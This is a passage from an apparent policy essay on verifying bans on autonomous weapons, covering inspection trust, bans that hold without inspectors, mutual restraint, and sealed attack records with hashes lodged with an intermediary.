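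A third party could reduce the danger if both sides believed it would report cheating and keep everything else secret. After Iraq, a weaker party has reason to doubt this. An armed group has even less reason to take part, because registering its weapons could reveal its workshops and suppliers. Outsiders would have to check such a group's weapons mainly through wreckage, witnesses and the group's own videos.

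### Agreements that work without inspectors

Some agreements have lasted with almost no checking. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although neither ban has compliance measures. Vaynman and Volpe count eight technologies that states limited without cooperative inspections.

One reason is that violations can be visible when a weapon is used. Doctors can examine soldiers blinded by a laser, and mines stay in the ground. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, run by non-governmental organisations, in practice serves as an independent check on compliance with the landmine treaty. Gubrud and Altmann propose a similar body for autonomous weapons. Its task would be harder, because an autonomous drone and a piloted one can leave the same crater. It could still collect evidence such as wrecks without antennas and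 recordings of attacks with no radio traffic. But drones piloted through fibre-optic cable emit no radio signals either, so investigators would also have to look for cable.

Mutual restraint can work too, if each side expects the other to answer a violation in kind. That gives little protection to a weaker side with no autonomous weapons of its own. Restraint is also easier when a weapon is not very useful. Armies lose little by giving up blinding lasers, but heavy jamming makes autonomy valuable. The record of unverified bans therefore suggests that trust is possible, but it is a poor guide to whether a ban on autonomous weapons would hold.

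The amount of checking governments accept also changes over time. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement. Rivals that already had informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a chance on intensive checks. If this is right, a checking scheme that engineers have already tested could be useful when rivals become willing to sign.

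For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise states to regulate behaviour more than possession, and to accept that they can respond only after the damage is done. A rule requiring a person to order each attack would regulate behaviour, and an army could start keeping sealed records of its attacks before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests lodging hashes of the recordings with a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording is genuine. A weaker state that depends on foreign aid might do this to reassure its donors. To be convincing, it would have to lodge a hash for every attack and let someone else choose which recordings to examine, because an army that chose them itself would release only the favourable ones.
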